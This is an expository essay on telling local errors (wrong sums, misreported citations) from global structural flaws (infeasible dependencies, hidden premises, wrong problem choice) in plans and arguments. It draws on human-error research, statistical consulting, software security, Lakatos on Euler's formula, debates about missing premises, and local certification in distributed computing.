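# Local errors and global structural flaws in plans and arguments

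## What separates a local error from a global flaw

A local error is a mistake in a plan or argument that a reader can show by checking one passage, step or source, such as a wrong sum or citation. A global flaw is a fault in how the whole is set up, such as a false assumption behind the design, a step that depends on something nobody can obtain in time, or work on the wrong problem. Psychologists of human error, consulting statisticians and software-security engineers have each drawn a version of this distinction under their own names. It matters because a reviewer, whether a person or an AI system, can check every sum and citation and still approve a plan that cannot work.

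### A plan with five faults

Suppose a charity wants to know whether tutoring raises exam scores. It plans a three-month study in 12 schools with 40 pupils each. Tutors will offer lessons after school, and the charity will compare the exam scores of pupils who attend with those of pupils who don't.

The planners give the total number of pupils as 440, though twelve times forty is 480. They also write that an earlier study found tutoring raised scores by ten points, when it found five. Both are local errors. A reviewer can check the total by multiplying and the citation by reading the study.

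The next fault is in the timetable. The planners will measure success by the summer exam results, which come out two weeks after their report is due. This is an infeasible dependency, a step that depends on something that will not be available in time. The plan can have this fault even if everything the planners write about the exams and the deadline is true.

They also plan to treat the gap in scores between attenders and non-attenders as the effect of tutoring. That only works if the two groups would have scored alike without tutoring. Pupils who turn up for an extra lesson may be keener than the rest, or their teachers may have sent them because they were falling behind, so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect. A framing assumption is something a whole plan takes for granted like this, often without stating it. It is also a hidden premise, an unstated claim that the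 argument needs for its conclusion to follow.

Finally, pupils in these schools get low scores because they miss school, and the teaching is fine. A perfect study would tell the charity whether tutoring helps pupils who attend it, and the charity would still not know what to do about the ones who are at home. This is a wrong problem choice: sound work on a question whose answer does not serve the purpose. (Tutoring might help a little anyway, which is part of what makes the fault hard to prove.)

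A reviewer who checks the plan sentence by sentence may find that only the total and the citation are false. The plan's other flaws are omissions, meaning that something is missing but no sentence in the text is wrong. The planners left out the date of the results, a fair comparison group and the attendance registers.

### Location, consequence and knowledge needed

A flaw's location, its consequence, and the knowledge a reviewer needs to notice it are separate properties. It is easy to confuse them by taking "global" to mean "serious and hard to see". Location is how much text a reviewer must read together to show the flaw, and consequence is how much of the work the flaw invalidates.

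| Fault | Location | Consequence | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 440 for 480 | One sentence | Slight | Multiplication |
| Misreported study | One sentence and its source | Anything from nothing to the whole study | Access to the source |
| Results come too late | The timetable and the exam calendar | No finding by the deadline | One date |
| Attenders taken as comparable | Recruitment, analysis and conclusion | The estimated effect; the scores stay usable | Basic training in study design |
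| Absence behind the low scores | The whole plan, and the schools themselves | The use of the answer, however correct | Acquaintance with the schools |

The misreported study is the clearest example of an error whose harm depends on how the plan uses it rather than where it appears. If the planners cite the study only as background, they can correct one number and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. But suppose they chose 480 pupils because that is enough to detect a gain of ten points. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect to be detected, so detecting a gain of five points takes four times as many pupils, 1,920, and the study as planned would probably miss it. The wrong total does far less harm, even in the statistics, since using 440 pupils instead of 480 would overstate the margin of error by about 4 percent.

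A single wrong sign can be worse than either. If the analyst mistakenly subtracts the attenders' average from the non-attenders', a five-point gain becomes a five-point loss, and the charity closes a programme that works.

Accident research has many cases of small errors with serious consequences. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason describes a physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5. He also recalls a bus driver in Wales who, in the summer of 1982, took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. Reason warns against assuming a "false symmetry" between the causes of an error and its effects. Managers, journalists and lawyers see deaths and presume a monumental blunder, he says, when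 often there was only a moment of absent-mindedness. The severity of the outcome depends largely on circumstances. At Chernobyl, he adds, an operator's slip was a necessary part of the chain of events but could not have destroyed the reactor by itself.

The opposite case, a fault in the framing that does little damage, is easier to overlook. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) describes a geneticist who wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations. Gamma rays made up about 7 percent of the dose from his neutron source, so he cut the recorded neutron doses by 7 percent, but he didn't remove the mutations caused by those gamma rays from his counts. A young statistician then fitted a line to the adjusted doses, so the whole neutron analysis rested on a mismatch between dose and effect.

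Kimball's equations show the size of the error. Let *b*ₙ and *b*ᵧ be the true effects of one unit of neutrons and one unit of gamma rays. One unit of the mixed dose produces 0.93*b*ₙ + 0.07*b*ᵧ mutations. The statistician attributed all of them to 0.93 units of neutrons, which gives a slope of about *b*ₙ + 0.075*b*ᵧ. His neutron slope was too high by about 7.5 percent of the gamma slope. The repaired analysis also needed a different significance test, but Kimball calls the new estimates only "somewhat different".

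How much harm a wrong framing does depends on how far it is from the right one, and sometimes the two are close. Kimball's geneticist is a reason to doubt the well-known advice that, in John Tukey's version, an approximate answer to the right question is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one. The statistician David Hand quotes this version and admits that he has never been entirely convinced by it.

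### Slips and mistakes

Research on human error has long distinguished slips from mistakes. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In his example, he is driving to the fish store, which is almost the same route as the one home, and he misses the turn and arrives home without fish. Norman excluded errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, which are mistakes, because they occur before there is an intention to carry out. In Reason's version, a slip or a lapse (a failure of memory) happens when actions do not go as planned, and a mistake happens when they do but the plan was inadequate.

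The part of Norman's work that applies best to reviewing is his account of why people miss their own errors. To catch an error, a person has to compare what happened with what should have happened, and both must be at the same level of description. In one of his cases, a driver wanted a passenger to adjust the side mirror but said "window". The baffled passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request through several frustrating rounds, still saying "window". On Norman's reading, whatever was monitoring the driver's speech checked only that "window" came out properly. A reviewer who checks that 12 schools of 40 pupils make 480 is working at that level too, and can check sums very carefully without ever asking whether tutoring was the right thing to study.

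Reason thought mistakes "much harder to detect" than slips. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's late book *A Life in Error*, quotes his explanation that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, and people may still debate it after it is found.

Aviation incident reports offer some evidence for this. In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) sorted the errors in such reports by type and by who had caught them. Most were lapses or mistakes, and air traffic control had to step in for most of these. There were few slips, apparently because pilots notice and correct them before anything worth reporting happens. This inference is indirect, since it rests on the absence of reports. A missed error also doesn't always come from a bad plan, because a pilot who forgets to do something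 can still have a good one. But lapses, like many mistakes, involve no visible wrong action to notice. Norman had similarly observed that when a person forgets both an action and the intention to do it, there is little to alert anyone.

### The error of the third kind

The two standard errors in hypothesis testing are seeing an effect that is not there and missing one that is. Kimball added an error of the third kind, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He called this definition "almost ludicrous", but showed that respectable people easily make the error.

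An engineer studying corrosion asked a statistician how to estimate the mean and variance from a list of 19 particle sizes, ranging from 25.6 down to 0.7. His method could not register anything smaller. The statistician was busy and gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which are the right tool for a sample with its lower end cut off. The engineer then calculated a value far outside the range of the reprint's table, but found no mistake in his arithmetic. The statistician realised only at a second, longer meeting that the 19 numbers were not a sample. The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and calculated, at successive times, what percentage of them exceeded a given diameter. The data were the percentages, and the diameters followed from when he chose to measure, so he needed a completely different method.

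Kimball says that the statistician would have avoided the error if he had known how people measure particles, or if he had looked carefully at the numbers. The last ten run from 1.6 to 0.7 in even steps of 0.1, which is unlikely for real particles. Only the first way of catching this global flaw required special knowledge. The flaw also left a local trace, the value that would not fit the table, but checking the arithmetic did not help explain it.

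Kimball thinks most errors of this kind come from poor communication between the statistician and the researcher, and he recommends preparation, patience and persistent questioning. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, which uses his term, puts more of the blame on mathematical taste. It argues that many statisticians pursue a question because it is tractable, when they should first work out what the researcher needs to ask.

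Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined this error as the probability that somebody has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. They vary how a problem is represented and see how that probability changes. For the charity, this would mean treating low scores as a teaching problem, then as an attendance problem, and asking how much the choice matters. But somebody has to think of attendance as a possibility, and training can make that harder. According to *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, which uses the same definition, an industrial engineer called in to a troubled organisation will tend to see inefficient flows of material, while consultants from other specialities see the troubles that their own fields deal with.

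### Bugs and design flaws

The distinction is clearest in software security. Gary McGraw's 2006 column *How Flawed Is Microsoft?* defines bugs as defects that people or tools can find by looking at code, and flaws as defects in the architecture, or overall design, of a system. His main example is the Windows Metafile format. In the late 1980s, its designers deliberately let image files contain code that a computer would run while decoding the picture. The feature worked as intended, but nobody had asked how an attacker might use it, and some experts estimated that at least a million computers were compromised through it. McGraw estimated, from long experience rather than a count, that defects are split about evenly between bugs and flaws.

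McGraw complained that much of the hundreds of millions of dollars Microsoft had spent on security by then went to hunting bugs. He recommended a separate exercise for finding flaws, in which people study the design documents, argue about how the product works and identify possible attacks. InformIT's *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, a chapter from his book, advises bringing in outsiders, because designers build up assumptions about their own system and a newcomer can more easily "assume nothing".

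### Kind or degree, and how capable a reviewer

McGraw came to see the difference between local errors and global flaws as a continuum. In *Avoiding the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, McGraw (2023) remarks that "Dividing things into two piles is never very clean" and describes a tool that blurs the division further. (He chairs the technical advisory board of the company behind it.) The tool reads a diagram of a system and applies rules, for instance that personal data travelling to the internet over plain HTTP is a threat. Someone had to think about the design to find that flaw the first time, but with the rule in place, the program finds it by matching. The flaw still lies in a combination of facts from across the diagram, which the program must put together, but finding it now requires almost no knowledge.

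The psychologists' categories also overlap. Reason ended up with three types of error instead of two. According to JoHo's *Summaries per chapter with the 1st edition of A Life in Error*, a study guide to his book, the problem with the simple division is that some errors have properties of both slips and mistakes.

The charity's plan addresses the wrong problem, and this is the best candidate for a flaw that differs in kind from a local error. A reviewer could compare every sentence in the plan with every other and never learn that the pupils are absent. Yet she might need only one page of attendance figures to find out, which suggests that the difference is in how much material she has.

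Finding a global flaw does not necessarily take a more capable reviewer. A school secretary who knows when the exam results come out will catch the infeasible dependency that a professor of statistics may well miss. The air traffic controllers in Alexander's reports were not better at flying than the pilots. McGraw's "easiest flaw in the world", forgetting to check who the user is, does not take exceptional ability to spot. However, he reported in 2023 that automating the search for bugs was straightforward while automating the search for flaws had "barely begun", so the tools of that time mostly lacked whatever finding flaws required.

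Experiments can at least partly separate ability from luck and inside knowledge. The usual method is to plant known flaws in a text and give it to reviewers, human or AI. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of the planted flaws that they report. A false positive is a reported flaw that is not real. False positives are simple to count when the reported flaw is in a sum. But if a reviewer objects that the charity should be studying absence, someone who knows the schools has to decide whether she is right.

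## Does every global flaw come down to one false premise?

One way to deny that global flaws are a separate kind is to reduce each of them to a false premise. On this view, a plan is an argument whose conclusion is that carrying it out will serve its purpose. An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, so a valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise. If a plan fails although everything the planners wrote is true, the argument needed a further claim that nobody wrote down. Once enough premises are added to make the argument valid, at least one of them must be false. Every plan that fails therefore has a false premise, stated or hidden, and a premise is a single sentence that a reviewer can check like a sum or a citation.

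If every global flaw comes down to one false premise, reviewers can do their job by writing out the premises and checking each one. Much of the work that people usually think takes judgement would then take only patience.

### The tutoring plan as a list of premises

The three global flaws of the tutoring plan go into this form easily enough:

- The exam results will come out before the report is due.
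- Pupils who attend the lessons would have scored the same on average, without them, as pupils who stay away.
- No other use of the money would do more for these pupils' scores.

The first premise is about as cheap to check as the wrong total, because somebody only has to look up a date.

Nobody can observe how the attenders would have scored without the lessons, so the premise about them can't be checked directly, but the charity can still gather evidence. If the two groups' scores already differed last year, the premise is doubtful. If the scores matched, the premise could still be false, because the attenders may be keener this year. The planners could also draw lots for the places, which would make the groups alike on average. These checks take effort, but a trained reviewer knows which ones to make.

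That no better use of the money exists is a claim about every possible use, including those that nobody has thought of. To confirm it, a reviewer would have to go through a list with no end. To refute it she needs only one example, such as a scheme that gets absent pupils back to school, and some reason to think it would do more good. Writing the premise down doesn't supply the example. (A modest charity may need only the claim that no other use is *much* better, but the search is the same.)

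### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

Mathematicians state their premises about as explicitly as anyone does, so mathematics is a good place to see how people look for a false one. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) imagines a classroom where a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters argue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In the footnotes, he recounts the real history behind their argument.

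The class has a conjecture that Leonhard Euler made in 1750. If *V* is the number of a polyhedron's vertices (corners), *E* the number of its edges and *F* the number of its faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and has a surface of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so the formula holds for the solid exactly when *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
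2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Either one edge disappears with the triangle, or two edges and a vertex do, and the total stays the same both ways. In the end a single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Each step depends on a smaller claim, or lemma. The surface has to stretch flat, each diagonal has to create a new face, and removing a triangle has to follow one of the two patterns. The pupils doubt all three. Lakatos says these doubts did not occur to Cauchy or many other excellent nineteenth-century mathematicians.

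He calls an example that refutes a lemma a local counterexample, whether or not it also refutes the conjecture. A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. (His terms classify examples by which sentence they refute, so they only partly match the distinction between local errors and global flaws.)

One pupil takes a triangle out of the middle of the cube's flat network. A face disappears but no edge or vertex does, so the lemma in step 3 is false. Euler's formula still holds for the cube, so this counterexample is local but not global, meaning that it undermines the proof but not the conjecture. The teacher repairs the proof with one word, saying that he removes *boundary* triangles. The pupil then removes eight of the ten triangles in an awkward order, and the eighth takes two edges and no vertex with it. The teacher has to fall back on the claim that *some* order of removal works,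 without saying which.

Even a fault in one line can be hard to repair. According to Lakatos, Euler noticed such a fault in one of his own proofs and abandoned the proof. Simon Lhuilier later repaired it with what he called a "trifling observation".

### The hollow cube and the guilty lemma

A cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hole inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces. Since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, it is a global counterexample. If the reduction is right, this solid must also refute one of the lemmas. It does, because whichever face you cut out, inner or outer, what remains can't be stretched flat. As a general principle, the teacher expects that if the conjecture is false, at least one of the claims in its proof is false.

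Some of the pupils don't look for that claim. Gamma wants to drop the conjecture and start again. Delta calls the hollow cube a "monster" and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. Beta lists exceptions, and when the list keeps growing he retreats to convex solids, where he feels safe. The teacher returns to the proof, finds the lemma that the counterexample refutes, and makes that lemma a condition of the theorem. The formula then covers only "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) sets out the stages of this method, uses the term "guilty lemma", and warns that people may have overlooked or misidentified the lemma.

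In the later parts of the dialogue, Lakatos gives a case of each. In one, a small cube sits on top of a large one. The surface can be stretched flat, yet vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, not the 2 that Euler's formula requires. Beta correctly blames step 2 of the proof, but he says the false lemma is "all faces are triangles", which would exclude even the ordinary cube, for which the formula is true. The teacher replies that the lemma is that a diagonal cuts a face in two. It fails here because the top of the large cube is now a ring, which a single cut doesn't divide.

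A cylinder exposes the overlooked lemma. It has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. If you remove the bottom, the rest stretches flat. With no vertices, the cylinder has no diagonals, so "every diagonal cuts a face in two" is vacuously true of it. The cylinder therefore refutes the theorem while satisfying every stated lemma. Alpha protests that everybody understood the faces to have diagonals and the network to stay in one piece, which it wouldn't if you removed the side instead of the bottom. Gamma answers that before the cylinder, Alpha could not even conceive that these assumptions might be false.

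Another pupil, Lambda, turns this into a rule called the Principle of Retransmission of Falsity. Whenever a global counterexample refutes no stated lemma, the mathematician must add one that it does refute. Currie explains that in such a case the stated premises did not establish the conclusion, so a hidden lemma must be added.

Mathematicians thus partly create the reduction to one false premise after they find a counterexample, and this can take them a long time. Lhuilier noticed the hollow cube in 1812–13, because a friend's mineral collection contained crystals with other crystals inside them. Cauchy's proof was then hardly two years old. But according to Lakatos, mathematicians of that period did not see an exception as a reason to re-examine the proof. Cauchy's hidden assumption, that all polyhedra are simple, can be stated in one sentence, but J. C. Becker first pointed it out in 1869.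 By then mathematicians had had both the proof and an example that refuted it for more than fifty years.

### A premise that is always available

Lambda's rule needs a restriction, because *any* lemma that the cylinder refutes will restore the theorem. For example, "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would restore it, but would also exclude the cube, which has 12.

For arguments in general, an even easier candidate is "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion". The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, calls this the associated conditional and points out that adding it makes any argument valid. For the charity, the conditional would be that if tutors visit these 12 schools and compare these pupils, the charity will learn how to spend its money. That premise is false, but a reviewer can discover this only by judging the whole plan. As Govier says,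 anyone who can assess the conditional can assess the original argument directly.

Lewis Carroll had already found something odd about such conditionals in his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps. Nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), but philosophers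 of logic now regard it as a classic.

On the usual reading of Carroll's dialogue, drawing a conclusion is a separate step from accepting the premises, and adding another premise cannot replace it. A reductionist can accept this, because the argument is valid once C is included, and a Tortoise who still refuses the conclusion has not found a flaw in it. But Carroll's point does apply to the reviewer, who may read the date of the exam results on one page and the deadline on another, accept both, and never connect them.

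Philosophers who study everyday argument disagree about a policy very close to the reduction. Leo Groarke defends treating ordinary arguments as deductive and filling in their missing premises. Govier objects that if this policy were unqualified, no argument would have bad logic, so critics could fault only the premises and nothing would count as a fallacy. The added premises also tend to multiply. In a short passage by two historians of science about Voltaire's attempts to weigh fire, she finds two simple inferences that would need seven or more extra premises to be valid.

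Filling a gap in an argument with a general premise raises a different problem. Garrett Hardin argued that sterilising a woman after her twentieth child would shock nobody, so the number could be lowered until it controlled the population. One could add the premise "whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme, socially significant one". That premise is easy to attack, but perhaps Hardin never held it. In comments added to *Is a Theory of Argument Possible*, Govier still insists that a clear reconstruction of an argument need not be accurate.

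Accuracy matters less when a plan is under review. If the charity can't report without the exam results, it needs them in time, whether or not the planners thought about it. Godden (2005) sets a condition that is harder to avoid. In *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, a reply to Groarke, he argues that a deductive reading is justified only if the arguer is aiming at the deductive standard, or ought to be. In *What is Wrong with Deductivism?*, Bermejo-Luque separately considers and rejects a related claim, that a conclusion follows only if it follows of necessity.

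The reasoning behind a plan is hardly ever meant to guarantee its conclusion. The planners expect tutoring to help because it helped in an earlier study. To make that inference deductive, one has to add a premise such as "whatever helped there will help here", which is false even though the original inference is reasonable. Deductive reconstruction will therefore yield false premises for good plans as well as bad ones.

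The reductionist's best reply is to be selective about which premises she accepts. She can weaken the premise to "tutoring will probably help here too", and she can refuse any premise that a reviewer could check only by judging the whole plan again. The second restriction rules out the associated conditional but not the date of the exam results. Lambda wants something similar when he asks for lemmas in the spirit of the original proof. But the associated conditional guaranteed that *every* flaw had a premise to go with it, and without that conditional some global flaws may have no usable premise.

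### Which premise is at fault

Even with a list of good premises, a failure does not show which of them is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist always derives a prediction from a hypothesis *H* together with other assumptions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ about instruments, conditions and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must work out what is wrong from symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

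The orbits of two planets show how much can depend on which premise we blame. Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that astronomers knew all the relevant planets, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he said it would be. Mercury also strayed, and he again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's account of Mercury's orbit showed in 1915 that this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

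W. V. Quine extended the point in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that a person can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Delta does this when he redefines "polyhedron". Lakatos also quotes a real mathematician, Ernest de Jonquières, who in 1890 protected Euler's formula by declaring that the hollow cube was two separate polyhedra.

The reductionist can reply that Duhem's problem concerns what people know, since Neptune existed before anybody had settled which premise to give up. She can add that a plan's reviewer is often in the watchmaker's position, because the reviewer can ask when the results come out without waiting for the study to fail. Both replies seem right, but they don't show that there is *one* false premise to find.

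The infeasible dependency in the tutoring plan is an example of this. The exam results come out on a certain date, the report is due two weeks earlier, and the report will use the results. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. The charity could move the deadline, set its own test, or perhaps persuade the exam board to release the marks early. Which statement counts as the mistake depends on what the charity is willing and able to change. A reviewer can report the conflict with certainty, but if she reports that the deadline is wrong, she is choosing which statement to change.

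### Twenty probable premises

David Makinson described a further difficulty in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked every statement in her book, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and believes each of them. Her earlier books contained errors, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. She therefore also believes that *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are not all true. Each belief looks rational, but they cannot all be true together.

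A plan can be likely to fail even when each of its premises is likely to be true. Suppose a plan needs 20 independent premises, each with a 95 percent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A reviewer who checks only whether each premise is likely will accept all 20 and approve a plan that will probably fail. For all 20 to have a 95 percent chance of being true together, each would need a chance of about 99.7 percent.

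The figure of 0.36 depends heavily on the premises being independent, which they may not be if the evidence for them is correlated. The plan has a 95 percent chance of success if the premises always fail together, but it is certain to fail if no two can fail together, because the twenty 5 percent chances of failure then add up to 100 percent. Nobody can tell which case applies by looking at the premises one at a time.

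The charity's plan can have a global flaw even if none of its premises about the schools, the pupils or the tutors is false. About a third of the time, all 20 premises turn out true and the plan works. It was still a bad plan if the charity staked everything on it in the belief that success was nearly certain. A reductionist will say that if the plan fails, some premise was false, and that people will be able to point to it afterwards. They may well be able to, but a reviewer has to judge the plan beforehand, when no particular premise deserves an objection.

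The flaw can still be stated as a false premise, but the premise has to be about the odds: "all twenty of these will probably hold". Anyone who has a probability estimate for each one, and knows that they are independent, can refute this by multiplying the estimates. So a flaw can belong to the whole plan and to no single step, and still be easy to show, though getting honest estimates is harder.

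### When no stated sentence is false

Omissions and choosing the wrong problem seem to be the clearest examples of global flaws that don't come down to a false premise. If the charity runs a perfect study of tutoring, the argument for the study's conclusion contains nothing false, but the conclusion still doesn't help the charity with the pupils who are at home.

The reductionist has to change the argument's conclusion. She says the plan was more than an argument about the effect of tutoring, because the charity wanted to know what to do. This longer argument needs the premise that the charity can decide what to do once it knows the effect of tutoring, and that premise is false. For omissions in general, she can add the premise "nothing that matters is missing from this plan".

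Govier would probably find this too generous. She warns against treating every assumption as a missing premise, because an argument requires many things that don't fill a gap between its premises and its conclusion. She also reports Dan Levi's more radical suggestion, from 1995, that missing premises are a problem only because analysts insist on forcing what people say into premises and a conclusion. His suggestion has some merit for essays and speeches. Plans fit that form more easily, since somebody has usually said what the plan is for, and it's fair to hold the planners to that purpose.

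But sometimes the purpose is in dispute. A reviewer might object that the charity should care more about whether pupils are happy and safe, and less about their exam scores. The hidden premise is then "exam scores are what this charity ought to improve", and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every fact about the schools. Some philosophers think such claims are true or false like any others. The reductionist needs these philosophers to be right, because otherwise the reviewer has different aims but hasn't found a false premise.

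The premise that nothing is missing also doesn't help a reviewer work out where to look, because the same premise could be listed for every plan. She can show that it's false only by naming what is missing, and by then she no longer needs the premise.

### Thinking of a premise and checking it

If premises can be about odds and purposes as well as facts, a reviewer who has found a global flaw can nearly always restate it as one false premise, or as a few statements that can't all be true. This doesn't necessarily make the flaw easier to find, because she has to think of a statement before she can check it, and thinking of it can require very different knowledge from checking it.

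Kimball's statistician relied on the premise that 19 particle sizes were a sample. He could have checked this by asking the engineer one question, but he didn't think to ask. Cauchy's lemma, that every polyhedron stretches flat after losing a face, is similar. Once someone states it, anyone who has seen the hollow cube can refute it in a moment. By contrast, a person can write "no better use of the money exists" under any plan without reading the plan, and almost all the work is in checking it.

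So the reduction makes some global flaws very cheap to *confirm*, without doing much for the person who has to notice them first. Quine once described mathematics as a field in which a person finds a proof by insight and good luck, and others can then check it. Lakatos objected that to hit on a mistake in an ordinary proof can take as much insight and luck as to hit on the proof, and that mathematicians have sometimes needed decades or centuries. (A computer can check a formal proof mechanically, but only after somebody has written out every premise.)

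Later reviewers benefit from flaws that others have already found. After Becker, a teacher could explain Cauchy's hidden assumption to a student in a few minutes. A charity that once missed the exam results can add "when do the results come out?" to its planning form, like a rule in the tool that McGraw described. Such lists come from past failures, so they help least with plans that fail in new ways.

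Writing out the premises can also help the first person to find a flaw. In Lakatos's classroom, Alpha suspects the lemma about stretching before he has any counterexample, and looks for a solid that will not stretch flat. He finds one shaped like a picture frame, for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 0, so it refutes Euler's formula as well. If the teacher had offered only the formula, Alpha would have had much less to test. According to a footnote, though, this class was "a rather advanced one", and historically people began to examine the proof this way only many decades later.

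## When local checks are enough: results from logic and computer science

Logicians and computer scientists have worked out in some detail when a reviewer can verify the whole by checking one small piece at a time. The simplest case is a formal proof, a list of lines in which each line must be an axiom (a statement the proof may assume) or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. If the last line does not follow from the axioms, there must be a first line that does not. That line is an invalid step, because it is not an axiom and no rule could have produced it from the earlier lines, which all follow from the axioms.

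A program can find an invalid step in a proof by checking each line against the few lines it cites. This requires no knowledge of the subject. Mathematicians write proofs in Lean, which checks them this way. Lean would have rejected Cauchy's claim that every polyhedron can be stretched flat, because nothing earlier in his proof implies it.

Lean can check that every step of a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, because their purpose isn't in the file. Suppose the charity's planners want to prove that the exam results will come out before their report is due. They define the slack as the day of the deadline minus the day of the results, declare that days are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and state the theorem that the slack is never negative. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the theorem is true of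 any two dates. If the deadline is day 200 and the results come out on day 214, Lean will still accept the proof, even though the results are two weeks after the deadline.

### Telling a path from a ring

A plan can also fail because its steps depend on each other in a circle. Suppose a funder will pay once the schools have signed up, the schools will sign up once the charity has hired tutors, and the charity can't hire anyone until the funder pays. Each arrangement is sensible, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find no problem.

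The same problem arises in networks of computers. Feuilloley (2019), in *Introduction to local certification*, imagines computers that form either a path, with two ends, or a ring. Each computer inspects only its direct neighbours, and at least one should raise an alarm if the network is a ring, but none should if it is a path. No program can do this, because each computer in a ring sees two neighbours, just like a computer in the middle of a path, and so it also stays silent.

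Numbering the computers doesn't help. Take a long numbered ring and cut it open at one place to make a path, then take the same ring and cut it somewhere else to make another. Whatever a computer can observe in the ring, it can also observe in at least one of the two paths, so any alarm in the ring would also be a false alarm on a path. (The opposite task, accepting rings and rejecting paths, is easy, since a computer at the end of a path has only one neighbour.)

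The solution is to label each computer with its distance from one end of the path. A computer labelled 0 must have exactly one neighbour. A computer with a higher label *d* must have one neighbour labelled *d* − 1, and its other neighbour, if it has one, must be labelled *d* + 1. A correctly labelled path passes all these checks. However a liar labels a ring, at least one computer will raise an alarm, because a computer with the smallest label always breaks a rule. If its label is 0, it has two neighbours instead of one. If its label is higher, neither neighbour has a label one lower.

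For the charity, the labels could be dates. The planners write down when each arrangement will be in place, and everything it depends on must have an earlier date. Because the plan is circular, no set of dates can satisfy this rule, so a reviewer who compares each arrangement only with the one it depends on will find at least one pair out of order.

Naor and Stockmeyer, in *What Can Be Computed Locally?*, studied network labellings that each computer can check by looking only a fixed distance away. The standard example is colouring a network so that no two neighbours match, which can be checked without extra labels. Korman, Kutten and Peleg, in *Proof labeling schemes*, later asked what resources are needed to verify global properties locally. In their schemes, one procedure assigns labels and another checks them. Researchers now call such labels certificates.

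### How long a certificate has to be

Twenty bits (zeros and ones) per computer are enough for distance labels in a network of a million computers, but the labels can't be much shorter. For example, if the labels repeat 0, 1, 2 along the path, each computer can check only that its neighbours have the labels before and after its own. A ring of six computers labelled 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 passes every check, even though it isn't a path.

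Feuilloley describes a general version of this trick. If the labels are too short, some pair of neighbouring labels must occur twice on a long path. One can cut the path at both places and join the middle piece into a ring, where each computer has the same labels around it as before.

*Locally Checkable Proofs* (Göös and Suomela, 2011) sorts properties of networks by how many bits per computer a certificate needs. One bit is enough to prove that a network can be coloured with two colours, because each computer's certificate is just its colour. Proving that two colours are not enough requires certificates that grow with the logarithm of the network's size, as the distance labels do. The most demanding properties need about *n*² bits per computer in a network of *n* computers, enough for a complete map of the network.

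If every computer in a connected network has a map of the whole network, practically any property of the network has a certificate. Each computer checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map matches its own surroundings, then uses the map to work out alone whether the property holds. This is hardly a local check any more, since it corresponds to giving every reviewer the whole plan and expecting each to be able to judge it.

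Feuilloley suggests that the size of the certificate measures how local a property is. This supports McGraw's view of local and global as two ends of a continuum, and it gives the continuum a unit. The measure doesn't require checking to be easy, and Korman and colleagues showed that verifying a result can sometimes take more bits of communication than computing it.

### Reading a few random bits

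Lean reads every line of a proof, and every computer in the ring has to check its neighbours. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, shows that anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correctly rewritten proof. If the statement has no proof of the agreed length, the checker rejects any text it is given with a probability of at least one half. After twenty independent checks, a false statement has less than one chance in a million of being accepted.

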